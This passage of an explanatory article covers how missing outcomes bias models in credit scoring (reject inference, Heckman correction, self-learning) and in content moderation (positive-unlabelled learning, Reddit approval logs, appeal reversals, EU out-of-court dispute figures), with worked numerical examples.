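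At the invented bank, 10% of the approved applicants with short histories default. If the analyst doubles that rate for the 400 refused applicants, 80 of them are labelled as defaulters and the estimated repayment rate for the whole group is 82%. Multiplying the rate by four labels 160 as defaulters and gives the correct figure of 66%, but the file contains no evidence for choosing four over two. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when outcomes are not missing at random, reject inference rests entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

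Under a lenders' rule of thumb that Nguyen takes from a 2006 textbook, the odds of repayment among approved borrowers should be two to four times the odds inferred for refused applicants. At the invented bank, the true odds are 9 to 1 among the approved and 1.5 to 1 among the refused, a ratio of six. An analyst who followed the rule would therefore reject the correct estimate as too harsh on the refused applicants.

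Credit bureaus collect repayment records from many lenders, so a bank can look up whether someone it refused later borrowed elsewhere and repaid. Crook and Banasik describe a study of business leases in which using such records brought the predicted share of bad cases much closer to the actual share. The method assumes that a person who defaults on one lender's loan would have defaulted on another's, though the two loans may differ in size and price. It also assumes that people who found another lender resemble those who didn't. It fails for applicants every lender refused, and Nguyen could not try it because France has no credit bureau.

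### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to correct for unrecorded information in 1979. It uses one equation for approval and another for repayment:

z* = wγ + u, with approval if z* is at least 0

y* = xβ + e, with repayment if y* is at least 0

Here w and x are recorded facts, γ and β are their weights, and u and e stand for everything unrecorded. The model assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If a loan officer notices something reassuring that also makes repayment more likely, ρ is positive. Among approved applicants, the average of y* is then

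xβ + ρH, where H = φ(wγ)/Φ(wγ)

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. H measures how favourable the unrecorded information must have been, on average, for an applicant with that file to get a loan. It is about 0.2 for someone with a 90% chance of approval and 1.4 for someone with a 20% chance, like the applicants with short histories. The analyst estimates the approval equation first, then calculates H for every borrower and adds it to the repayment equation, so the correction is largest for borrowers who had the lowest chance of approval.

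The assumed normal distribution supplies much of the missing information. Suppose the invented bank's file contains only the length of each credit history. The bank cannot tell whether a 90% repayment rate among approved applicants with short histories means that the whole group is reliable and ρ is zero, or that the group is less reliable and the officer chose well. A fact that affected approval but not repayment would help, such as random assignment to strict and lenient loan officers. Researchers have that advantage with New York's judges.

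The correction can go badly wrong. At Nguyen's bank, it produced an estimated default rate of 1% for all applicants, although 5% of approved borrowers had defaulted and the bank had presumably rejected the riskier applicants.

Statisticians have also looked for the opposite kind of fact, called a shadow variable, which predicts repayment but played no part in the decision. Bücker shows that a good scorecard rules one out because the lender designed it to use every recorded fact that helps to predict default, so any fact left out is probably of little use. An earlier analysis of the German bank, which Bücker co-wrote, used months at the current address, which had almost no bearing on either approval or repayment. It estimated that the odds of approval were 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one with the same file. Bücker's new calculation gives a range for that figure from 1.6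 to about 630,000. A similar search through 1.8 million applications to Lending Club, an American online lender that published data on the people it declined, also found no usable variable.

### Hand and Henley's objection

In their 1993 paper *Can reject inference ever work?*, David Hand and William Henley argued, by Crook and Banasik's account, that an analyst can apply the default rate of approved applicants to refused ones only if outcomes are missing at random given the facts in the new model. This condition fails if the old decision used something that affects repayment and is missing from the new model. Suppose the old scorecard penalised court judgments for debt and the new model leaves them out. Approved applicants will then have fewer judgments than refused applicants who match them on everything in the new model, and repayment data from approved applicants alone cannot show how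 much difference this makes.

The argument is valid, but its premises don't hold for every lender. If a lender automates all its decisions and keeps every variable from the old scorecard, approval depends only on recorded facts, so rejected applicants' outcomes are missing at random. The lender can then use approved loans to estimate the right default rate for any kind of applicant it sometimes approved. Manual overrides, new privacy rules or a change of data supplier can break this condition.

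Even a fully automated lender has no funded applicants below its cut-off to compare with those it rejected. The lowest credit score among Lending Club's funded applications in 2014 was 662, and 66% of declined applications had lower scores, so any prediction of how those applicants would have repaid is an extrapolation from people with higher scores.

The objection also applies only to inference from approved cases alone. Bureau records and randomly approved loans add outside evidence, while parcelling and Heckman's method add outside assumptions. But a weak assumption may not support many conclusions. Bücker assumed that among the German bank's existing customers, a good risk was at most 1.65 times as likely to be approved as a bad risk with the same file. Nine of the scorecard's weights had looked statistically significant when estimated from approved loans. Under this assumption, only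 one of them, the weight for the worst credit-bureau class, still had a definite sign once sampling error was included.

Hand and Henley were concerned with unbiased estimates of default risk. A lender may be satisfied with a model that ranks applicants a little better, and imperfect guesses about refused applicants might still help with that. Only data on how those applicants would actually have repaid can show whether the guesses help, and very few lenders have any.

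### A lender that refused almost nobody

Crook and Banasik obtained data from a British lender that had accepted almost everyone who applied for one of its products during part of 1997. The lender had recorded which of the 12,208 applicants its scorecard would normally have refused, about a third of them. The researchers could therefore hide these applicants' outcomes, try to infer them, and check their inferences against what had happened.

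The study found very little to gain from inferring what rejected applicants would have done. On the ranking scale used for the New York algorithm, a model trained only on the people the lender would have accepted scored 0.7818 among all applicants, compared with 0.7837 for a model trained on everyone. Even perfect inference would therefore have added only about 0.002. Reweighting lowered the score to 0.7765.

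The researchers then built a stricter artificial scorecard that accepted only the safest fifth of applicants in England and Wales. The model trained on that fifth scored 0.7821, and the one trained on everyone scored 0.8049. This gap is larger, but some of it may be due to sample size, since the first model had 1,289 training cases and the second had 6,446. Reweighting lowered the score to 0.7374. Extrapolation barely changed the share of applicants classified correctly, and Crook and Banasik called it "both useless and harmless".

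Most of the error came from not knowing the default rate among all applicants. The model trained on the safest fifth classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly with a cut-off based on its own training data, and 72.6% with a cut-off based on the true overall default rate. The second figure is within a percentage point of the result for the model trained on everyone. A lender in this position would gain more from a good estimate of the overall default rate than from new weights for every fact on the application form.

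In this data, testing a scorecard only on approved loans also overstated its performance. The model trained on the safest fifth scored 0.8654 among people like those in its training data, but 0.7821 among all applicants.

This weakens the more favourable results from France. Nguyen's test data contained only approved loans, and on these the scorecard performed about as well without reject inference as with it. Nguyen concluded that reweighting and parcelling reduced overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training data than on new cases, but the gap between training and test performance narrowed because training performance fell. Nguyen also counted smaller standard errors as an advantage, but they shrank because the calculation treated repayment as known for all 198,587 applicants.

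### Self-training and the Monedo experiment

Newer methods infer outcomes only for some refused applicants. In self-training, a model fitted to approved loans scores the refused applicants, and the analyst adds the most confident predictions to the training data as if they were real outcomes. The analyst then refits the model and repeats the process. *Reject inference applied to logistic regression for credit scoring* (1993) describes an earlier, similar method called iterative reclassification. Self-training assumes that confident predictions are usually correct. If refused applicants differ so much from borrowers that these predictions are wrong, each round trains the model on errors from the previous one.

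*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version meant to limit such errors and tests it on data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The data covered 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 rejected ones, with 2,409 facts about each. Most usefully, Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. In this sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way.

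The method, bias-aware self-learning, works as follows:

1. Train an algorithm on accepted applications to measure how unusual a new one is. Set aside the rejected applicants who look least like accepted ones, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who look most like them, because they add little information.
2. Fit a simple logistic regression to the accepted loans and use it to score a random sample of the remaining rejected applicants.
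3. Label only those with the highest and lowest predicted risk. Add more defaulters than repayers, since rejected applicants are probably riskier.
4. Train the actual scorecard, a more powerful model made of many decision trees, on the enlarged dataset.
5. Repeat the labelling and training until the scorecard stops improving.

Different models do the labelling and the final scoring, to help keep the scorecard from reinforcing its own errors. The first step contributed most to the results.

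The last step requires measuring improvement without knowing what rejected applicants would have done. Kozodoi and colleagues use a method they call Bayesian evaluation. They draw a random outcome for each rejected applicant, using the default probability from an earlier scorecard, and then test the new scorecard on accepted and rejected applicants together. They repeat this many times and average the results. An applicant with a 70% predicted risk counts as a defaulter in about 70% of the draws.

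The table shows how several methods performed on the randomly approved loans. The last column gives the default rate among applicants whom each scorecard would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | Ranking score | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by credit-bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
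| Extrapolate with a fixed cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's method in two steps | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The older methods made little difference, much as Crook and Banasik had found, and several increased the default rate. Bias-aware self-learning reduced the default rate by 1.8 percentage points. This evidence is stronger than in most studies because the lender approved the test loans at random, but it comes from a single lender with very high default rates. In simulations, the method helped only when the lender accepted fewer than about 20% of applicants, and it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost through missing outcomes.

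Better evaluation raised estimated profit more than better training did. Estimates of the scorecard's ranking score were off by 0.123 on average when based on tests on accepted loans, compared with 0.011 for Bayesian evaluation. Using US figures for loan sizes and interest rates, Kozodoi and colleagues estimated that self-learning would increase profit by up to 2.1 cents per dollar lent, while choosing the approval rate with Bayesian evaluation would increase it by up to 5.7 cents. This fits the British finding that a wrong cut-off did more damage than wrong weights.

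Bayesian evaluation still depends on probabilities from a scorecard trained on selected loans. In a simulation where staff overrode the scorecard on the basis of a hidden fact, the estimates became less accurate but remained much better than those from accepted loans alone. Heckman's method outperformed self-learning once staff had overridden more than about a fifth of decisions, but did very badly when the scorecard decided almost everything. Lenders rarely know how much unrecorded information influenced their past decisions, so it is hard to choose between the two methods.

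### Confident Inlier Extrapolation and the kickout measure

Without a random sample like Monedo's, researchers need some other way to compare methods. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), an earlier paper by Kozodoi and others, proposed the kickout measure. It starts from the borrowers whom a scorecard would accept before reject inference. After reject inference, some previously rejected applicants take their places, and the measure asks whether the people they displaced were good or bad risks. In simplified form,

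kickout = share of bad borrowers displaced − share of good borrowers displaced

Suppose the original scorecard accepts 100 people, of whom 10 default. The new one replaces 20 of them, including 5 of the 10 defaulters and 15 of the 90 repayers. The kickout score is 5/10 − 15/90, or 0.33. Replacing people at random would give a score of about 0, and replacing exactly the 10 defaulters would give 1.

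The measure uses only known outcomes, but it ignores whether the 20 newcomers repay. If all of them default, the lender has 25 bad loans instead of 10, and the kickout score is still 0.33. A high score shows that the new scorecard is better at identifying bad risks among people the old one accepted, not that the lender has found good borrowers among the people it used to refuse.

This matters for *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025), which uses kickout to test a method called Confident Inlier Extrapolation. The method identifies likely repayers and likely defaulters separately. For each class, it discards rejected applicants who look unusual compared with known members of that class, then labels the remaining applicants about whom a classifier is most confident. It adds a fixed number from each class to the training data and repeats the process. The paper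 tests the method on data from Lending Club and Home Credit, a consumer lender, and averages kickout over approval rates from 1% to 100%.

In the study's experiments, methods with better kickout scores generally ranked borrowers with known outcomes less accurately. Confident Inlier Extrapolation consistently beat earlier methods on kickout and stayed competitive on ordinary ranking in most experiments. A 2026 version of the study, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, presents it as making credit decisions both more accurate and more inclusive. But both measures are calculated on accepted borrowers, so either could be misleading about rejected applicants, and kickout cannot show whether the newly included people would repay.

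*Hidden Tails* (2026) notes that Lending Club recorded some facts differently for rejected applicants and borrowers. For instance, a rejected application shows the amount the person requested, while a funded loan may show a smaller amount set by the credit department. An algorithm that measures how closely rejected applicants resemble borrowers may partly be measuring these differences in record-keeping.

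### Does reject inference make lending fairer?

Supporters see reject inference as a way to reach people whom lenders have wrongly excluded. Mirpourian (2024) presents it this way in *Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference*, written for Women's World Banking, an organisation that promotes women's access to finance. Ribeiro and Raimundo argue that a model trained only on accepted clients can harm people who have historically been left out.

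By contrast, *Reject Inference*, a study outline on a University of Edinburgh website, points out that past unfairness may have left some groups overrepresented among rejected applicants. Methods that label these applicants could then amplify the unfairness.

An example shows how both can be right. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 80% of each group would repay. The lender holds women to a stricter standard. It approves 800 men, of whom 720 repay, and 400 women, of whom 380 repay. It refuses 200 men, of whom 80 would have repaid, and 600 women, of whom 420 would have repaid.

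A model trained on approved loans would estimate repayment rates of 90% for men and 95% for women, so it would favour women. Suppose the lender somehow learns the true share of refused applicants who would have repaid, 62.5%, and assigns that rate to each of them. The estimates become 84.5% for men and 75.5% for women. The estimated overall default rate is now correct, but women appear riskier than men because the lender gave the same rate to a mostly reliable group of refused women and a mostly unreliable group of refused men.

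Reject inference can therefore create a disadvantage that a model trained on approved loans would not have had. With different numbers, it could remove a disadvantage instead. The effect depends on whether the inferred rates are right for each group, and they can be wrong for some groups even when the average for the whole pool is correct.

A similar risk exists in payment fraud, where blocking a transaction hides whether it was fraudulent. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning in E-Commerce Payment Fraud* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the scoring rule used to train a fraud blocker, including a rule for transactions that an older system had blocked. Training on blocked transactions as well as approved ones made the new system more precise than training on approved ones alone. But the paper warns that the method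 can carry over the older system's bias if that system acted on facts the newer models don't have.

The Edinburgh outline proposes to compare methods by their "inferred" fairness on Lending Club data. This would use guesses about rejected applicants to judge other guesses about them. A random sample like Monedo's would be a more direct test if it were large enough to estimate default rates separately for refused men and women. It might not be very expensive. In experiments by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how severely missing outcomes distorted a lender's model.

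## Records that contain only objections in content moderation

Content moderators often work from logs that record only user reports, removals by moderators, and appeals against those removals. Most posts on a large site never enter such a log. A moderator may have read an unlogged post and found it acceptable, or nobody may have checked it, and a developer who trains a filter on the log usually can't tell which.

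Reddit, a discussion site, does log the comments that moderators approve as well as the ones they remove. Volunteers moderate each of the site's communities, called subreddits, and normally only a subreddit's own moderators can read its log, which goes back 90 days. Outsiders can work out which comments have disappeared, but the ones that remain include some that moderators approved and others they never reviewed.

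### How positive-unlabelled learning uses such a log

For positive-unlabelled learning, the logged violations are the confirmed examples and all other posts form the mixed pool. As before, x stands for the features, here those of a post. Let y be 1 if the post breaks the rules, and r be 1 if the log lists it as a violation. The simplest methods assume that every violation has the same chance, c, of entering the log and that acceptable posts never enter it. Then

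P(r = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x)

because a post has to break the rules and then get caught. Suppose c is 20%, half of all posts with a certain link are scams, and 1% of holiday photos break a rule. The log will contain 10% of the posts with the link and 0.2% of the photos. A model trained to predict what enters the log will put both risks five times too low, but it will rank them correctly. A moderator with time to check 100 posts a day needs only the ranking.

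Estimating how many posts break the rules also requires c, the share of rule-breaking posts that moderators catch, which can't be calculated from the log alone. If 10% of posts with a certain link are in the log, every post with that link could still be a scam, with moderators catching only one in ten. Outside knowledge can supply c. If every copy of a certain message is known to break the rules, the share of copies in the log equals c, and dividing the model's predictions by c gives the true probability that each post breaks the rules.

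A raw list of user reports also doesn't fit the equation's assumption about acceptable posts, because people report posts they merely dislike. The list fits better once a moderator has confirmed each report.

Some methods in *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* treat every unlogged post as acceptable and then correct for the errors this causes. Others search the unlogged posts for ones that look nothing like the known violations, treat those as reliably acceptable, and train an ordinary classifier on the two sets. According to the survey, the classifier performs much worse if the search mistakes violations for acceptable posts. Even when the search succeeds, a filter trained on clear cases such as scams and holiday photos has no borderline posts in its training data.

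### When some violations draw more reports than others

The ranking can fail when c varies. Suppose two groups of users each write 1,000 posts. In group A, 10% of posts break the rules and readers report 20% of the violations. In group B, 5% break the rules and readers report 60% of the violations. The log then contains 20 posts from group A and 30 from group B, or 2% and 3% of each group's posts. A model trained on it would rate group B's posts as one and a half times as risky as group A's, although they are actually half as risky. As with the invented bank, more data of the same kind would not help.

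The fix is to replace c with a reporting rate that depends on the post, e(x), and count each logged violation 1/e(x) times. Group A's 20 logged posts, divided by 0.2, represent 100 violations, and Group B's 30, divided by 0.6, represent 50. This gives the right answer only because the example gives the reporting rates. To estimate the rates from a log, researchers often assume that reporting depends on fewer features than rule-breaking does. If reporting depended only on the group, a developer could find a message that always breaks the rules and compare how often each group's copies are logged.

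Other methods assume that blatant violations are more likely to be logged than borderline ones. This is plausible for many sites, and it can preserve the ranking of posts, since people are most likely to report the posts most likely to break the rules. The assumption doesn't help with groups A and B, where the group that breaks the rules less often gets more reports.

Reporting rates also change when a platform redesigns its forms. Meta must soon let Facebook and Instagram users in the EU reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Reports could then rise even if the number of illegal posts did not, and a model trained on logs from before and after the change could wrongly learn that behaviour had worsened.

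### Approved comments on Reddit

Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, could compare approved comments with comments that no moderator had reviewed because some subreddits choose to publish their moderation logs. The full collection covered more than 400 subreddits and 4 million moderation actions over more than two years. Samory used 49 English-language subreddits, each with at least 100 approved and 100 removed comments, and excluded very short comments and those on which moderators had taken conflicting actions.

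The approved comments included insults, sarcasm, arguments about race and gender, and complaints about the moderators. On most measures of language, such as anger, swearing and toxicity, they fell between the removed comments and the never-reviewed ones. Yet other users gave them the highest scores of the three groups. They resembled removed comments more in tone than in meaning. When Samory matched each approved comment with the comment closest in meaning from each of the other groups, the never-reviewed match was closer in two-thirds of the subreddits.

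Researchers building moderation filters had mostly lacked approved comments and used whatever remained online in their place. To find out how much this mattered, Samory ran the following experiment in each subreddit:

1. Draw equal numbers of removed, approved and never-reviewed comments, and hold back a tenth of them for testing.
2. Train one classifier to separate removed comments from never-reviewed ones, and another to separate removed comments from approved ones. Both were logistic regressions on word counts, with extra weight for words that appear in few comments.
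3. Test each classifier on both tasks.
4. Repeat the process ten times with new samples.

The table gives the median accuracy across subreddits. Guessing would score 50%.

| Examples of acceptable comments in training | Tested on removed and never-reviewed | Tested on removed and approved |
|---|---|---|
| Never-reviewed comments | 74% | 58% |
| Approved comments | 60% | 66% |

The classifier in the first row appears to perform well when tested on the same kind of data it learned from. On the choices moderators actually faced, its accuracy fell to 58%, and it recognised only 46% of approved comments. It would have removed the other 54%, slightly more than a coin toss would have.

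For example, suppose users of a subreddit write 1,000 heated comments and 1,000 calm ones. Moderators review 300 of the heated comments and 10 of the calm ones, and remove half of each. Of the 155 removed comments, 150 are heated, compared with 700 of the 1,690 unreviewed comments. If unreviewed comments are treated as ones to keep, a filter that removes every heated comment will be right about 97% of the removed comments and 59% of the unreviewed ones. Its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each would be 78%. But the filter would keep only 5 of the 155 comments that moderators approved, and its accuracy on moderators' decisions would be exactly 50%, because heat predicts which comments they review but not what they decide.

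Samory found signs of the same pattern on Reddit. The classifier trained on never-reviewed comments was more likely to reject an approved comment if it contained swearing, sexual words or the word "you", and less likely to reject one with elaborate prose or a high score from users. But these traits explained only a small part of its errors.

### Substitutes for approved comments

Few developers can obtain approved comments, so Samory tested five ways of choosing better substitutes for them from unreviewed comments. Samory then measured how well each classifier separated removed comments from approved ones.

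| Stand-in for approved comments | Accuracy | Approved comments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 58% | 46% |
| Lowest scores from users | 59% | 54% |
| Closest in meaning to removed comments | 59% | 53% |
| Highest scores from users | Similar to lowest scores | Fewer than with lowest scores |
| Written by users with earlier removals | Below the random sample | – |
| Most toxic | Worst of all | – |

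The best substitutes saved more of the approved comments but raised overall accuracy by only one point. Toxic comments probably did so badly because many of them broke the rules but had escaped review, so the classifier learned from violations marked as acceptable. A developer needs examples that look bad but are acceptable, and can't identify them from a log of removals.

These results come from older classifiers that counted words, which cannot detect sarcasm or tell a quoted insult from a real one. Current language models can do much better, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how a filter built today would perform. Subreddits that volunteer to publish their logs may also not be typical. But the test is flawed for any type of model, because a filter can score well against never-reviewed comments by predicting what attracts a moderator's attention.

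Even a full log of approvals and removals would not give a single clear standard to learn. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes two audits in which moderators judged old comments from large subreddits. The moderators disagreed with each other on 13% of comments in one audit and 23% in the other, and with what had happened to the comments 28% and 26% of the time. A human moderator would match the log about 72% to 74% of the time, which makes the 66% in Samory's study look less poor, although the comments came from different samples. Some of a classifier's apparent errors may be cases where another moderator on the same team would have reversed the logged decision. A classifier also learns the norms of whoever labelled its training data.

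Koshy and colleagues built a tool that predicts which cases will divide a team and sends those to a panel. In a simulation on a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset, where crowdworkers applied a real subreddit rule, 60% of cases needed a panel. Panels make decisions fairer to users. They also leave a better record, because several votes on one comment show how doubtful the case was.

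### Verification bias

Doctors face a similar difficulty when they evaluate a medical test. If they confirm the diagnosis for only some patients, those cases can make the test look more or less accurate than it is. This is called verification bias, and the standard reference is a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test and 100 of them have the disease. The test is positive for 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors follow up all 170 positive results but only a tenth of the 830 negative ones, among whom they find 2 ill patients and 81 healthy ones. Among the patients they followed up, the test detected 80 of 82 ill patients, or 98%, and cleared 81 of 171 healthy ones, or 47%. Among all 1,000 patients, it detected 80% of the ill and cleared 90% of the healthy.

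If the doctors chose the tenth at random, they can multiply those results by ten and recover both true figures. If they chose patients with other worrying symptoms, multiplying gives the wrong answer, as reweighting did for the invented bank.

Moderators may check every post a moderation filter flags, but they see the posts it passes only when a user complains. They rarely discover the violations it misses, so the filter seems to catch nearly all violations. Moderators could estimate how many it misses by checking a random sample of the posts it passes. User reports can't replace that sample, because people don't report at random.

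Appeals against removals are selective too. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, explains that people who appeal usually believe sincerely that they did nothing wrong, while deliberate rule-breakers seldom appeal. A single appeal button attracts many appeals with little chance of success, and a longer form discourages people who doubt that anyone will listen.

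A hypothetical platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. Thirty of the 50 wronged users appeal, as do 95 of the other 950, and the platform judges every appeal correctly. It reverses 30 of 125 appeals, or 24%, which is 3% of all removals. The true error rate is 5%, which neither figure measures. The platform then introduces a one-click appeal form, and 40 of the wronged users and 360 of the others appeal. The reversal rate drops to 10%, and reversals rise to 4% of removals, although the moderators' decisions have not changed.

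### A minimum number of wrongful removals

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that appeals can set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, though they accept that appeals can't measure the total. Suppose F of a platform's removals were wrong by its own rules. Nobody knows F, but the platform knows R, the number of removals it reversed on appeal. If each reversal corrects a wrongful removal, then R cannot be larger than F, no matter who appeals or why. When wronged users don't appeal, R falls further below F, so the minimum is less informative but still correct.

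The minimum is useful if the platform has set an error budget, b, which is the largest share of removals it is prepared to get wrong. In the paper's illustration, a platform with a budget of 3% makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000 of them. The budget allows 30,000 wrongful removals, but the platform has already admitted to 47,000, or 4.7%, so it is over budget even if the other 953,000 removals were all correct.

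Some reversals may not be admissions of error. A platform might restore a post as a gesture of goodwill, for instance. If ε is the share of such reversals, then

F ≥ (1 − ε)R

and the platform has missed its target whenever (1 − ε)R/D is greater than b. With the illustration's numbers, the finding holds as long as more than 30,000 of the 47,000 reversals were genuine. The break-even value of ε is 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this value alongside any finding. A reader can then judge whether more than a third of successful appeals could really have been mistakes or favours.

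The argument rests on several conditions:

- Every reversal must concern one of the million removals, and no removal may count twice. A platform can't simply divide this month's reversals by this month's removals, because some of the reversals will concern older posts.
- The person who hears the appeal must have the same evidence as the first moderator and apply the same rules just as strictly.
- Apart from the share ε, a reversal must mean that the removal was wrong under the platform's own rules.
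- The platform must have fixed its target in advance and meant it to apply to this set of removals. If the 3% was a long-run average or an aspiration, the reversals show only that this set exceeded it.

The requirement to apply the same rules is hard to meet when a policy has changed since a removal. TSPA notes that platforms often judge the appeal under the new version, partly to avoid training staff in old rules. A platform that has relaxed a policy could then reverse thousands of decisions that were correct when moderators made them. Mismatched records are another likely source of false alarms. For example, a table of restored posts may include posts restored in bulk after engineers withdrew a faulty filter. Agarwal and colleagues think this sort of mismatch is the first thing to suspect when the check finds a problem.

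A platform can run the check while appeals are still arriving. In the illustration, the number of reversals would cross the limit after about 64% of the eventual total. Checking the count every day doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm, because the count can only grow.

### What a low number of reversals means

A platform that reverses 10,000 of every million removals might have made 10,000 mistakes or 500,000, so staying under a budget for reversals doesn't prove that it moderates well. If only 2% of removals can be appealed, reversals can't exceed a 3% budget, however bad the decisions are. One error can also cause many removals but few appeals, for example when a platform adds a harmless picture to a bank of banned images and deletes every copy. Appeal reviewers who misread a rule the same way the original moderators did will uphold the mistakes.

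A platform can also lower its count by rejecting more appeals, which creates an awkward incentive. The check gives weaker protection to people who appeal less often. If two language groups suffer the same number of wrongful removals, the check could expose the problem only for the group that complains.

User reports can set a similar upper limit on the share of harmful content a platform catches. Suppose the platform in the illustration confirms, after reports from users, that it wrongly left up 140,000 other posts. Even if all 1,000,000 removals were correct, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7%. Deducting the 47,000 reversals lowers the limit to 87.2%. The platform therefore cannot have met a 95% target, whatever share of the missed posts users reported. This limit is valid only if the million includes every removal of violating content in the area concerned. If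 another team removed some of it and kept separate records, the calculated limit would be too low.

Estimating the actual error rate takes a random audit, in which experts re-examine a sample of removals. Comparing the number of reversals with the highest number of errors consistent with the audit is a useful test of the audit and the records, but a bad test of moderation. Suppose the audit gives an upper limit of 40,000 errors, with 97.5% confidence, and the platform has reversed 47,000 removals. Then either the audit's limit was too low or the records don't meet the conditions above. With a sound audit and sound records, reversals would exceed the limit at most 2.5% of the time, no matter how good or bad the moderation was. If moderation got worse, a sound audit would give a higher limit, so the comparison would not reveal the change.

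The paper, by researchers at Meta, is entirely theoretical. It doesn't run the check on any platform's records, so it doesn't show how often real reversals exceed a real error budget. The European Commission counted about 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU contested through platforms' own complaint systems over two years, and platforms overturned about 30% of them. But there is no set target to compare these reversals with. EU law makes platforms publish indicators of accuracy but doesn't make them commit to an error budget in advance. They can also define accuracy as the share of decisions that survive appeal, in which case comparing the figure with the appeals would be circular.

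### Europe's out-of-court appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act also lets people take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, decides whether platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube have followed their own policies, taking human rights into account. People can challenge the removal of their posts, the suspension of their accounts, or a platform's decision to leave up something they reported. The figures below, from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), cover April 2025 to March 2026 and include only disputes in which reviewers saw the content.

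| What the user challenged | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Decision to leave content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspension | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives an overall figure of 74% for October 2025 to September 2026. This is the share of platform decisions found to be wrong in nearly 5,000 reviewed disputes, out of 43,000 that the centre received, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). People brought those disputes because they thought the platform was wrong, so the 74% does not show how often platforms are wrong across all their decisions.

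Organised groups strongly influence the results. Three civil society organisations that campaign against hatred or monitor it supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up in the year to March 2026, close to half of the total. The centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 68% of these disputes. The rate was 84% for digiQ, a Slovak association, and 64% for NEVER AGAIN, a Polish one. These groups look for posts that seem to break the rules and submit them in batches, so their success rates depend partly on how well they choose. Belgium, where the third organisation is based, sent the most eligible disputes per person, but this is only weak evidence that Belgians see worse moderation than other Europeans.

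Cost also affects who complains. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that all eleven certified bodies are free for users, and that platforms pay even when they win. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei argue that the fee structure now rewards the number of cases rather than the quality of decisions, and call for empirical research on its effects.

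The mix of cases changes from one report to the next. The centre began accepting fraud disputes in December 2025, and by the following summer these were its largest category. It found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 scam cases that platforms had left up, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*. If those cases made up about 1,000 of 5,000 reviewed disputes, the rate for the rest was still about 71%, so scams explain only a few points of the rise from 59% to 74%. The overall percentages can't show how much of the remaining rise came from worse decisions by platforms, stronger cases from users, or other changes in the mix.

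Platforms also influence which disputes get a proper review, since the centre often depends on them for the content. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two. When a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. In the year to March 2026, it overturned 1,714 decisions after review, upheld 1,193 and made 7,378 default decisions, mostly about suspended accounts. Default decisions don't establish whether the platform was right. Had the centre reviewed all 10,285 cases, it could have found fault in anywhere from 17%, if platforms were right in every default case, to 88%, if they were wrong in every one. Applying the 59% overturn rate from reviewed cases to the rest assumes that the two groups are similar, which is doubtful because only 35% of the suspensions that reviewers could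 examine were mistaken.

A platform's critics also cannot add the centre's findings to a count of reversals like the 47,000, because the centre's decisions are not binding and a platform that ignores one has not admitted an error. After more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three civil society groups, Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. The findings do suggest that platforms' own appeal systems miss some wrongful removals. If so, there are more wrongful removals than the reversals alone would indicate.

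The centre's counts are easier to interpret than its percentages. In the year to March 2026, its reviewers found 1,006 posts that platforms had left up in breach of the platforms' own hate speech rules. If we accept the reviewers' judgement, that figure is a minimum, regardless of how the complaints reached the centre in Dublin. Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, told Courthouse News in *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* that the data point to patterns, but that regulators must decide whether a platform is systematically failing to comply. To estimate how often platforms leave hate speech up, regulators would need a random sample of all posts, including those nobody reported.

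## Treating a past decision as the right answer

A platform that can't find out which posts broke its rules can still train a filter on its moderators' decisions. Developers of hiring software often train it on recruiters' past choices, and developers of language models train them to reproduce written refusals.

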